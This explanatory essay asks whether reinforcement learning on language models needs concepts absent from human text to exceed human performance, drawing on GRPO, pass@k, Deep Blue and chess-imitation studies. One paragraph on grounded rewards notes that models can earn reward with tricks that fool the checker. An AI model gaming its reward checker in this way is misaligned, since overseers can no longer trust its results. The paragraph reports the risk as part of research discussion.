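# Does superhuman reinforcement learning in language models require concepts absent from human text?

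## The question and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. They first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, most of it by people. This produces the base model. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely.

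A reward for a correct answer doesn't specify how to reach it, so a model in the second stage need not keep to human methods. The usual precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess purely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Researchers who studied its network reported that it had formed chess ideas missing from human play. A language model, by contrast, starts with human writing. Can reward take it past the best human performance using only the ideas in that writing, or must it form ideas absent from it? People who argue about this use "new", "concept" and "capability" in several senses, and some of their disagreements are about what the words mean.

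### From predicting text to earning rewards

The form of reinforcement learning at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer, by comparing a final number with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the standard formulation. The model receives a problem x and samples an answer y, working included. The checker returns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training looks for the network parameters θ that maximise the expected reward:

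J(θ) = E over problems x [ E over answers y [ r(x, y) ] ]

The inner average is taken over the answers that the model with parameters θ gives to x. Since the reward is 0 or 1, that average is the probability p that the model solves the problem in one attempt, and J is the model's average success rate over the training problems.

The procedure works from samples because no one can average over every possible answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm, the model might write eight answers to the same problem, which the checker then marks. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus that mean, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.) The procedure then adjusts the network to make the correct token sequences more likely and the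 wrong ones less likely. Training reinforces only answers that the model wrote itself, without showing it a solution.

If all eight answers fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 minus 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems a "dead zone", and they can be common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training the model Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school arithmetic problems. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups. In another 14.5% every answer was right, which also gives an advantage of zero.

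*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a toy task in which the model has to enter a three-colour passcode. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained model entered it correctly in 60% of samples, and GRPO raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 samples contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero. A person who kept a list of failed codes would have found the right one fairly soon, but the model's samples were drawn independently from the same distribution, without using earlier failures to rule out codes.

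The exact zero is partly an artefact of subtracting the group mean. Nie and colleagues instead used a fixed score, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from its errors. With groups of four, test accuracy after training was 73.8%, against 28.4% for the version with the group mean. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%. But their proof that this push raises the chance of success assumes that the chance starts above zero. The starting chance matters because the gradient of the success rate p, meaning the direction and steepness of improvement as the network changes, equals p multiplied by an average over the correct answers. At a success rate of one in a billion, the gradient is therefore close to zero.

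All of this applies to one problem at one point in training. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems it can solve may help it solve others that it currently can't, though researchers dispute how far this goes. Developers can also help directly. *Max Out GRPO Signal* describes giving the model the opening of a reference solution and letting it finish, which makes many dead problems learnable, but the opening then comes from outside the model.

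### Counting what a model can solve

Whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The set of problems it solves this way is its coverage, which some papers call "support" or "reasoning boundary". If the model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

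In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, supplied the estimator in general use. The experimenter draws n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With 200 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 100, the fraction is (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), about 0.25, and the estimate is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1% straight into the earlier formula would give 63%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

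Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred samples works, so it overstates how well Codex would perform as a product, where the user would still have to find the working program. But this measure, called pass@k for k samples, suits the question of which problems a model can solve at all, and Yue and colleagues use it to compare models before and after RLVR.

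They also acknowledge two weaknesses in this measure. First, a model can reach a correct number through faulty working, so they read some of the working by hand. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Second, if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, tokens drawn at random would eventually produce any solution.

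### Eliciting a capability and creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build on much the same observation. A language model assigns nonzero probability to a vast range of token sequences, good and bad, so asking whether the base model "could have" produced a given solution is uninformative because the answer is nearly always yes. Li and Liu instead ask which behaviours a model can produce under finite budgets of sampling, search and training, and they call this set the model's accessible support. Further training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one if it enlarges the set. Elicitation is close to what other papers call sharpening, where solutions that the base model already produces become more common and no new ones appear.

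Their argument about reward starts from a common variant of the objective, which subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible distribution q under this objective has an exact form:

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution over answers, R is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, so Li and Liu use the term "free-energy perspective." It multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If β is 0.1, a correct answer gains a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000, over a wrong one. Correct answers that made up 1% of the base model's output come to make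 up more than 99%. Correct answers that made up one in a million rise to about 2%, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A benchmark score can therefore rise sharply even if the model can't produce any answer it couldn't produce before, which is why Li and Liu don't accept a higher score as proof of a new capability.

Li and Liu sort behaviours by how reachable they are. Some lie in basins, where the base model produces them routinely, and some lie in tails, where they appear only under heavy sampling. Others lie behind barriers, which means the model would have to pass through a series of unlikely intermediate steps to reach them. If a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each right one time in ten, a complete solution appears once in ten billion attempts. A procedure that could check each step and keep the good ones would need about a hundred tries. Li and Liu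 place genuine creation behind these barriers and credit it to the search, the feedback on partial work or the tools that accompany the reward. Behaviours beyond the barriers have no probability at all under the base model, so neither imitation nor reward has anything to build on.

The scheme is useful but imprecise. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, and whether a solution counts as accessible depends on the sampling budget. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is within reach for a laboratory that samples 100,000 times but not for one that stops at 256. The formula also assumes the penalty, which Yue and colleagues describe as optional in RLVR, and it treats each problem separately, whereas a real network carries what it learns on one problem over to the next.

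### What counts as a concept

A capability is something a model can do, and it may or may not involve a concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of AlphaZero, defines a concept, in a way that can be tested, as a unit of knowledge that is useful, minimal and teachable. Useful means that it helps with some task, minimal means that irrelevant information has been removed, and teachable means that another learner who acquires it should do better. The concept of a beak, for example, helps a learner recognise birds, leaves out a particular bird's colour and the branch it sat on, and can be taught in a minute. A memorised answer to a single exercise, by contrast, helps only with that exercise.

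Teachability is the most important of these terms because it turns a philosophical question into one that experiments can test. Schut and colleagues tested whether concepts could be taught, first to a second network and then to chess grandmasters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar test for scientific discoveries by machines, which is whether human scientists, once taught, can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. An explanation alone would not be enough, because a language model can write a persuasive one that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Whether an idea counts as teachable can also depend on the learner, since another network might learn an idea that no person can.

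A concept is also different from a word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*. English has only one, but English speakers can still tell the two colours apart. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Xeno-Interpretability* to distinguish having a word from having a representation.

### Four meanings of "new"

In the weakest sense, something is new if it is a result nobody has produced before. When two forty-digit numbers are multiplied for the first time, the product is new and correct, but it contains no idea.

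*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden's description of combinational creativity, "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas", alongside her account of exploratory creativity, a search through a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a system that deliberately looks for new combinations. It breaks published papers into component ideas, scores which sets of components would make a coherent research direction, and picks the coherent sets that researchers are least likely to think of. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played the celebrated move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies that move as exploratory. If that classification is right, a move can surprise experts without introducing a new concept.

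This report's question is about concepts that are new in a stronger sense, meaning absent from human text. The closest category in Boden's scheme is transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a conceptual space. The standard example is non-Euclidean geometry, which its inventors could state in Euclid's own vocabulary by altering one postulate. So a concept may be new in this sense and still be fully expressible once someone has found it. Where the existing vocabulary is too clumsy, people can coin a word, as *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends for concepts that machines have and humans lack.

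The strongest case would be a concept that humans could not grasp even with help. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for these and discusses the conjecture that nothing important in a network's behaviour depends on them. Pierucci and colleagues lean the other way, noting that an idealised space of internal states allows more distinctions than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions cannot be described. But they say that whether trained models use any of these is an empirical question, and answering it would not settle whether superhuman reinforcement learning requires concepts absent from human text.

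A new combination is hard to distinguish from a new concept, because almost any concept can be spelled out in older terms. A smartphone, for example, is a telephone with a computer in it. The definition by Schut and colleagues helps somewhat, since it treats a combination as a concept once a learner can apply it as a unit to many other problems and teach it to others. A concept can also be absent from human text without being new to humans. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, which would include a craftsman's trick that nobody ever wrote down. Human text also gains concepts over time. It did not contain "smartphone" a century ago, and any idea that people learn from a chess program enters the writing on which the next language model trains. A claim of novelty therefore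 refers to a particular body of text at a particular date, and absence from a corpus too large for anyone to read is hard to prove.

### Two questions in one

People debating this question often confuse what RLVR adds to a base model with what superhuman performance requires. The first question compares two models, and pass@k provides direct evidence about it, while the second compares a model with people. In this report, "superhuman" means better than the best human result on a stated task under stated conditions.

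Whether RLVR creates a capability is a separate question from whether the model uses a concept absent from human text. If every step in the earlier solution with ten unlikely steps were a textbook technique, training that made the whole chain reachable would create a capability in Li and Liu's sense without adding any concept to those in the textbook. A base model might also write down, once in a thousand attempts, an idea that no person has had. RLVR would then only elicit the idea, but the concept would still be new. So showing that RLVR only sharpens would not settle whether human concepts are enough, nor would showing that it extends coverage mean that the model had invented anything.

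Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman performance: more computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not have. Only the last requires a new concept. A program can beat every person at some tasks by applying familiar techniques a million times without tiring or making mistakes, so we can't tell from the score alone which source explains the performance.

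## The case that human concepts are enough

People who think human concepts suffice rely on the first two of those sources, more computing power and new reasoning over existing knowledge. They argue that a system could beat every person using only ideas found in human writing, by making fewer mistakes, looking further ahead, covering more fields at once than any individual, or combining known ideas that nobody had combined before. There is less evidence for the last of these than for the others.

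### Making fewer mistakes

Suppose a calculation takes 100 steps, each using a textbook technique, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A solver that gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, reaches the right answer with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A second solver that gets each step right with probability 0.999 succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. It uses the same techniques as the first and succeeds about 150 times as often.

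By the same arithmetic, a machine can outperform people on long tasks. An expert who gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step calculations correctly, while a machine that gets 99.9% of steps right completes 90%. At 500 steps, the expert completes fewer than 1% correctly and the machine about 61%.

Rewarding correct final answers could plausibly produce this improvement. The 95% solver gets the 100-step problem right about once in 170 attempts, so about one in 22 groups of eight samples contains a success for GRPO to reinforce. If training raised the solver's per-step accuracy to 99.9%, pass@1 would rise from 0.6% to 90%, while pass@256 would rise only from 78% to nearly 100%.

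The example assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic, and ignores that careful people check their work. Including checking strengthens the argument, because checking is a human technique that makes a solver more reliable. A solver that errs on 5% of steps but catches and repairs 98% of those errors leaves only 0.1% of steps wrong, the same as the 99.9% solver. The example's main limitation is that it assumes a chain of known steps leads to the answer, and we don't know how many hard problems are like that.

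### Searching further

The usual precedent for search is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Deep Blue*, a paper by the machine's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describes an evaluation function, a formula for scoring a position, that drew on more than 8,000 features. Many were ideas that any strong player knows, such as king safety, a rook on the seventh rank, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture. The designers wanted to include every evaluation term in the chess books.

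Deep Blue could examine billions of positions before choosing a move, which no person can do, but the ideas it used to judge them came from people. It played through its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions per second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A search of that length covered every line to an average depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and followed forcing sequences further.

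Speed was only part of Deep Blue's success, though. An earlier version that searched 50 to 100 million positions per second lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Campbell and colleagues decided that its search was acceptable and spent most of the time before the rematch on a new evaluation function. They added some features to fix faults that had shown up in the games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also raised the number of chess chips from 216 to 480, so we can't tell from the result how much was due to better chess knowledge and how much to faster search. Both changes fit the view that human concepts are enough.

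Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, showing that human concepts and a great deal of search could beat the best human player under match conditions. The result leaves open whether a program limited to those concepts could have matched AlphaZero.

### Learning from many people at once

Deep Blue's engineers put its chess knowledge in by hand, whereas a language model begins by imitating people. Such a model can still become better at chess than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The records contained only the moves and the result, with no board and no statement of the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a low rating on that site, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 in games against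 the chess engine Stockfish.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours the moves it rates most probable. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its data would, including the blunders. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, where every expert contributes equally on every input, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores.

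A low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose 100 weak players face the same position, 20 of them find the best move, and the other 80 are spread evenly over 20 worse ones. The best move gets 20 votes and each of the others gets 4, so a model that plays the most popular move gets the position right. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the rate at which the 1000-rated model played Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

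A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is a lack of variety, since players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share. So the experiment supports the claim that a model can exceed the players it imitates, but it gives little reason to expect imitation to carry a model past the world's best players. Zhang and colleagues also say they offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. These limits are compatible with the view that human concepts are enough, because the models that did surpass their players did so with moves those players made.

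Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. To study the three effects separately, they took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and had simulated experts write about it. Each expert had some facts right and some wrong. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the text. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on text from 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

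People often share misconceptions, and a vote among them may then give the wrong answer. The second effect, skill selection, relies instead on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer every question in their own field correctly and every question in the other's field wrongly. Each scores 50% on an exam divided equally between the two fields. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text about cryptography, a model that merely reproduces the mix of answers in the text scores 90%. In the experiments, GPT-2 came close to perfect accuracy even when each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

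A model can become superhuman on a test that spans many fields by drawing on what different people in its training data knew. This won't make it better than a lawyer at law, because someone in the training data already had the answer to every question it gets right.

### Joining known ideas

The third effect in the taxonomy, skill generalization, covers questions that no single expert can answer. One person might know which town an author was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town, but neither alone can name the river at the author's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on single facts and on 80,000 two-fact questions that each fell within one expert's field. The model then answered 34% of two-fact questions that crossed fields correctly, against 20% for a baseline that used simple patterns of which names occur together.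 It got more than 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, which makes the task much easier by splitting the question into two look-ups, each of which some expert could have done.

So a model can join knowledge that no one person held, though in this experiment it was much less reliable at this than at voting or selecting. Combining methods in research is also much harder than linking two facts. Controlled studies of skill composition test more difficult combinations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions to open problems by having language models revise programs and using automatic scores to select among them.

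*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes a smaller search of this kind. Language models proposed changes to a GRPO procedure for training a small model in mathematics, software ran each proposal, and the results guided the next round. One proposal, from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, raised accuracy from the original procedure's 48.0% to 64.0%. It combined settings that had already worked with a rule that gave the small model harder problems when it was doing well and easier ones when it was struggling. Schoolteachers would recognise the idea of adjusting difficulty this way. Yang sums up the dissertation's results by saying that AI "compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity", and reports that this search found better settings and improved algorithms but no fundamentally new methods.

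Abreu and colleagues say their taxonomy doesn't capture what they call skill discovery. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a model could also acquire a skill that none of its sources had, or whether it would ever need to.

### Why training begins with human methods

RLVR may also tend to stay with human ideas, because it reinforces only the model's own samples and so has to start from patterns learned from human text.

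Reinforcement learning also does little to replace a human method that already works. Suppose 20 of 100 sampled answers to a problem are correct, 19 by a textbook method and one by an unfamiliar method. All 20 earn the same reward, so under Li and Liu's formula the textbook method remains 19 times as common as the unfamiliar one.

That changes if the unfamiliar method works better. Suppose the model uses the textbook method 999 times in 1,000 and succeeds with it 20% of the time, while the unfamiliar method, used once in 1,000, succeeds 90% of the time. If developers repeatedly train the model to imitate its own successes on fresh problems, its odds of using the unfamiliar method rise 4.5-fold each round. After five rounds that method is the more common one, assuming that the success rates stay fixed and that no penalty holds the model near its starting point. I think this seriously limits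 the argument from training. Human text makes the model likely to start with human methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using them. The argument is much stronger for ideas that the model would almost never produce by chance.

### Whether pretraining sets the ceiling

Pretraining produces the base model, and post-training is everything after it. Yang makes the stronger claim in the dissertation that post-training can't elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, and that pretraining therefore sets the ceiling on performance.

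The main evidence is an experiment with 1,000 questions and worked solutions written by a Google model, Gemini Thinking Experimental. Yang used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already had some post-training, for 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. About half of the answers in the training set were wrong, and training on the full pool of 59,000 examples did not improve the results much further. Yang concludes that the model could already reason and that the examples taught it to write out its reasoning.

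That reading seems fair for much of the improvement, since 1,000 examples, half of them with wrong answers, seem unlikely to have taught a model that much mathematics from scratch. But the experiment doesn't establish a limit on improvement. It used distillation, meaning imitation of a stronger model's solutions, so it didn't test what reinforcement learning can add. The dissertation also lists a model trained by imitation on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6% on the same competition, and leaves open whether 1,000 examples could achieve that. The comparison can't show whether the ability behind the extra 22.6 points was also latent after pretraining or whether the longer training added something.

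The word "elicit" is also a problem, because if it means bringing out an ability that is already there, then it is true by definition that nobody can elicit an absent one. The substantive claim is that post-training can't create a capability, in Li and Liu's sense of making previously unreachable behaviour reachable. Quick success at elicitation is weak evidence for that claim.

Even if pretraining fixes a ceiling on what a model can do, that ceiling could be higher than the level of the best human. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by weaker players, and the models surpassed everyone in their data without any reinforcement learning. Someone could therefore accept all of Yang's claim about pretraining and still expect language models to become superhuman on many tasks.

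### Are some tasks closed to known ideas?

These arguments show that beating people doesn't logically require new concepts, but they leave open whether training will produce any. Deep Blue's success with human ideas is no evidence that a program given only a reward would settle on the same ones. Success on some tasks also doesn't show that human concepts are enough for every task.

In principle, few tasks seem out of reach for a system that only recombines human concepts. A formal proof is a finite sequence of steps under agreed rules, so a program that listed all possible proofs would eventually reach every provable theorem. Chess is finite too, and a program with unlimited time could play it perfectly from the rules alone.

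Yang offers an example from physics as a personal interpretation, not as proof. Einstein's 1915 equations of general relativity implied that a universe containing matter could not stay static. Einstein thought the universe was static, so in 1917 he added a term that allowed the equations to describe a static universe. In 1929 Edwin Hubble published evidence that distant galaxies were receding, as they would in an expanding universe. Yang thinks the episode suggests that a creation can contain truths its creator failed to recognise, and that AI may one day surpass its makers by more than brute effort.

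I think the case fits the view that human concepts are enough at least as well as it fits the opposing view. The conclusion followed from equations that a person had already written down, and another person, Alexander Friedmann, worked with a changing universe in 1922. The equations also allowed a contracting universe, so astronomers still had to look. Some questions can't be answered by recombining existing ideas because they require a measurement.

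The harder objection is about how much computation the search requires. Suppose a solution takes 100 elementary moves, with ten options at each move. There are 10^100 possible sequences, far too many for any computer to search. If someone finds useful bundles of ten moves each, the solution takes only ten bundles. With ten bundles to choose from at each stage, there are 10^10 sequences, which a machine working at Deep Blue's average speed could go through in about 80 seconds.

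Every bundle consists of known moves, so the solution can be called a recombination of known ideas. But a bundle that helps on many problems and can be taught to another learner also meets Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept. A task could therefore be solvable in principle by recombining known moves, but out of reach in practice until someone finds the right bundles. Deep Blue's designers could take bundles from grandmasters and chess books. For an unsolved problem, the useful bundles may not be in any book, and the system would have to find them itself.

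## The case that passing humans forces new concepts

If no book contains the bundles that an unsolved problem needs, a learner has to get them elsewhere. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) expect them to come from the learner's own experience. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero, and Sutton helped pioneer the field.

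### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton write that imitating people reproduces many human abilities competently but "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They give two reasons. First, developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. Second, new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs can't be in the existing data, because nobody has found them yet. The second reason shows that the data lacks these results, but not that it lacks the concepts needed to reach them, since an unproved theorem may still follow from ideas that every mathematician knows.

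Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent can't discover strategies that experts undervalue if its rewards depend on those experts' advance judgements. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it will favour recipes that look good to experts. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tastes, a strange recipe that tastes good can score well. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on consequences like this "grounded".

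Silver and Sutton use history to argue that an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" unless it tests its ideas against the world. An agent that learned from people's thoughts and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one that did so 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles.

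This comes close to the claim that passing humans takes new concepts, since the move from spirits to mechanics introduced new ones, such as a precise notion of force. But the ancient agent is limited partly by the answers used to grade it. If the experts' answers are wrong, training rewards the experts' errors, however original the agent's ideas are. RLVR in mathematics mostly avoids this problem because the answers are usually right. Silver and Sutton count the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning on a language model as an early success for learning from experience. Their essay therefore gives a reason to think that grounded reward removes a limit on what a learner can achieve, but showing that the learner needs new concepts to pass that limit takes more argument.

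### From reward to concept

That argument can run as follows. A reward for correct outcomes is the same whether the solution is strange or familiar. On some tasks, the best way to act depends on a regularity that no person has named. With enough training, a learner finds this regularity because acting on it earns more reward. A learner that uses it on many problems has a concept absent from human text.

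The claim about reward is almost true by definition in RLVR, although the optional penalty for drifting from the base model favours familiar solutions. The choice of problems matters more. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts it, changing the source of reward doesn't necessarily change the source of experience. A laboratory can replace its human graders with a program and still train only on competition problems, where a new concept would earn little extra reward because people wrote the problems to be solvable by known techniques.

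When a reward depends only on the result, a model can also earn it with tricks that fool the checker. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, calls reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. Strange behaviour after heavy training may therefore come from a fault in the checker rather than insight into the task.

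### Where unnamed regularities might lie

Not every task has unnamed regularities worth finding. Noughts and crosses has none, because people already know how to play it perfectly. The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer drew a similar contrast within physics at a panel reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025). Particle physics already has theories that predict some quantities to several decimal places, so a machine would struggle to improve on them with a framework of its own. Cranmer thought atmospheric flow was more promising, because physicists can't describe its large-scale behaviour from first principles.

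In mathematics it is hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs a new concept. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that the model used tools that had been standard in number theory for decades, though the problem had resisted experts for so long that it might have seemed to need a new idea. The mathematician Thomas Bloom credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide command of technical machinery. Will Sawin of Princeton added that no human had found it obvious why the proof's central move works, so a proof can evidently surprise experts even when it is built from tools they already know.

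### A constructed example

An invented task shows when a learner would need a new quantity. Suppose the only textbook guidance on firing a certain clay is that thick pots and wet pots take longer. The pots have walls 1 to 10 millimetres thick and contain 1% to 10% water. The shortest safe firing time, in minutes, is the thickness multiplied by the square of the water percentage. No textbook defines this product, which we can call the load. A pot 8 millimetres thick with 2% water and a pot 2 millimetres thick with 4% water both have a load of 32, so both need 32 minutes. A firing earns a reward of 1 if the pot survives and the firing lasts no more than 10% longer than necessary, and 0 otherwise.

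A learner could do without the load by collecting rules of thumb, each giving one firing time for a narrow band of thicknesses and water contents. About 4,700 such rules would cover every pot. In 100,000 practice firings, the learner could try each rule about 20 times, which might well be enough to tune them all. It would then score as well as a learner that knew the formula, so the reward would not favour the formula over the rules.

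If the grain of the clay also varies over a tenfold range, and the firing time is proportional to it, covering every pot takes more than 760,000 rules. 100,000 firings would reach fewer than one in seven of them. A learner that had worked out how the three properties combine could set the firing time for any pot, including pots unlike those it had practised on.

*The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) proves a general result of this kind in a mathematical model. The model's agent treats each situation as a combination of concepts, so it can use evidence about one situation to draw conclusions about another. This ability makes up for scarce data and loses its value when data are abundant. Data can still be scarce in reinforcement learning on games and mathematics, where practice is easy to generate. Even millions of practice games of chess, for example, leave nearly all possible positions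 unvisited.

More recently, in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. A learner with limited memory can't store a rule for every situation, which favours compact quantities like the load. But the hypothesis also implies that the learner always works with approximations, so it may settle for a rule much less accurate than the exact one.

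A learner can do far better than any person without any notion of the load. Suppose the clay again has two properties and the best potters use 90 rules of thumb. If the pots' thicknesses are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many pots between 2 and 4 millimetres thick as between 4 and 8, well-chosen rules would let the potters succeed with about a quarter of them. A learner with 1,000 rules of the same kind would succeed with about 70%. Each of the learner's rules is missing from the textbooks, but it helps only with one narrow band of pots and so isn't much of a concept. The pressure to form the concept of the load comes later, as the required success rate approaches 100% or the number of properties grows.

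The load meets Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, since it helps with every pot and a potter could learn it in a minute. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that concepts relevant to decisions should distinguish between states that are different. The load fits this too, since it separates pots that need different times and groups the thick dry pot with the thin wet one. But a perfect score on familiar pots doesn't prove that a learner uses the load, because 4,700 rules would produce the same score. A pot 12 millimetres thick would be a better test, because the formula covers it and none of the rules do.

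### Whether training gets there

A learner that starts with the potters' 90 rules earns a reward on about a quarter of its firings. It earns slightly more if it splits one rule into two better ones or uses a crude version of the load, so training can improve it in small steps. If the reward came only after 20 successful firings in a row, the same learner would earn it about once in a trillion attempts. The formula for the clay would be the same, but the reward would give the learner almost no help in finding it.

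This second version fails a condition that the AI researcher Jason Wei describes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. He says imitation is useful for getting a model's success rate above zero, but after that the model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's. That supports the argument for new concepts wherever human methods already succeed some of the time. It offers much less support where they never succeed, and a new concept would often matter most on those tasks.

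Even when a reward does arrive, training has to identify what earned it. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview with the robotics researcher Eric Jang, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts AlphaGo's training with simple reinforcement learning on a language model, which has to discover which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo's tree search looked ahead through possible continuations and proposed a better move at every turn, giving the network a target to learn from. This difference weakens success in Go as evidence about language models, because AlphaGo had much more precise guidance than a single reward at the end.

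Practice can also be too slow, expensive or dangerous. Cranmer expects reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are quick and nearly free, as in Go, but experiments on physical systems take time and money. His fellow panellist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described using it to steer the proton beam of the Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. This is a problem for the case for new concepts, because regularities that nobody has named seem most likely in complicated physical systems, where trial and error is often slowest, most expensive or most dangerous. A simulator would make practice quick and safe, but it may leave out whatever its designers didn't know.

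### "Will invent" and "must invent"

One clear example would confirm the forecast that reinforcement learning *will* produce new concepts. It would not show that reinforcement learning *must* produce them to pass humans, because that claim rules out every other route. The learner with 1,000 rules is a counterexample to the general form of this stronger claim. The claim could still hold for particular tasks, but its defenders would have to show that no feasible amount of search with known ideas beats the best human at those tasks.

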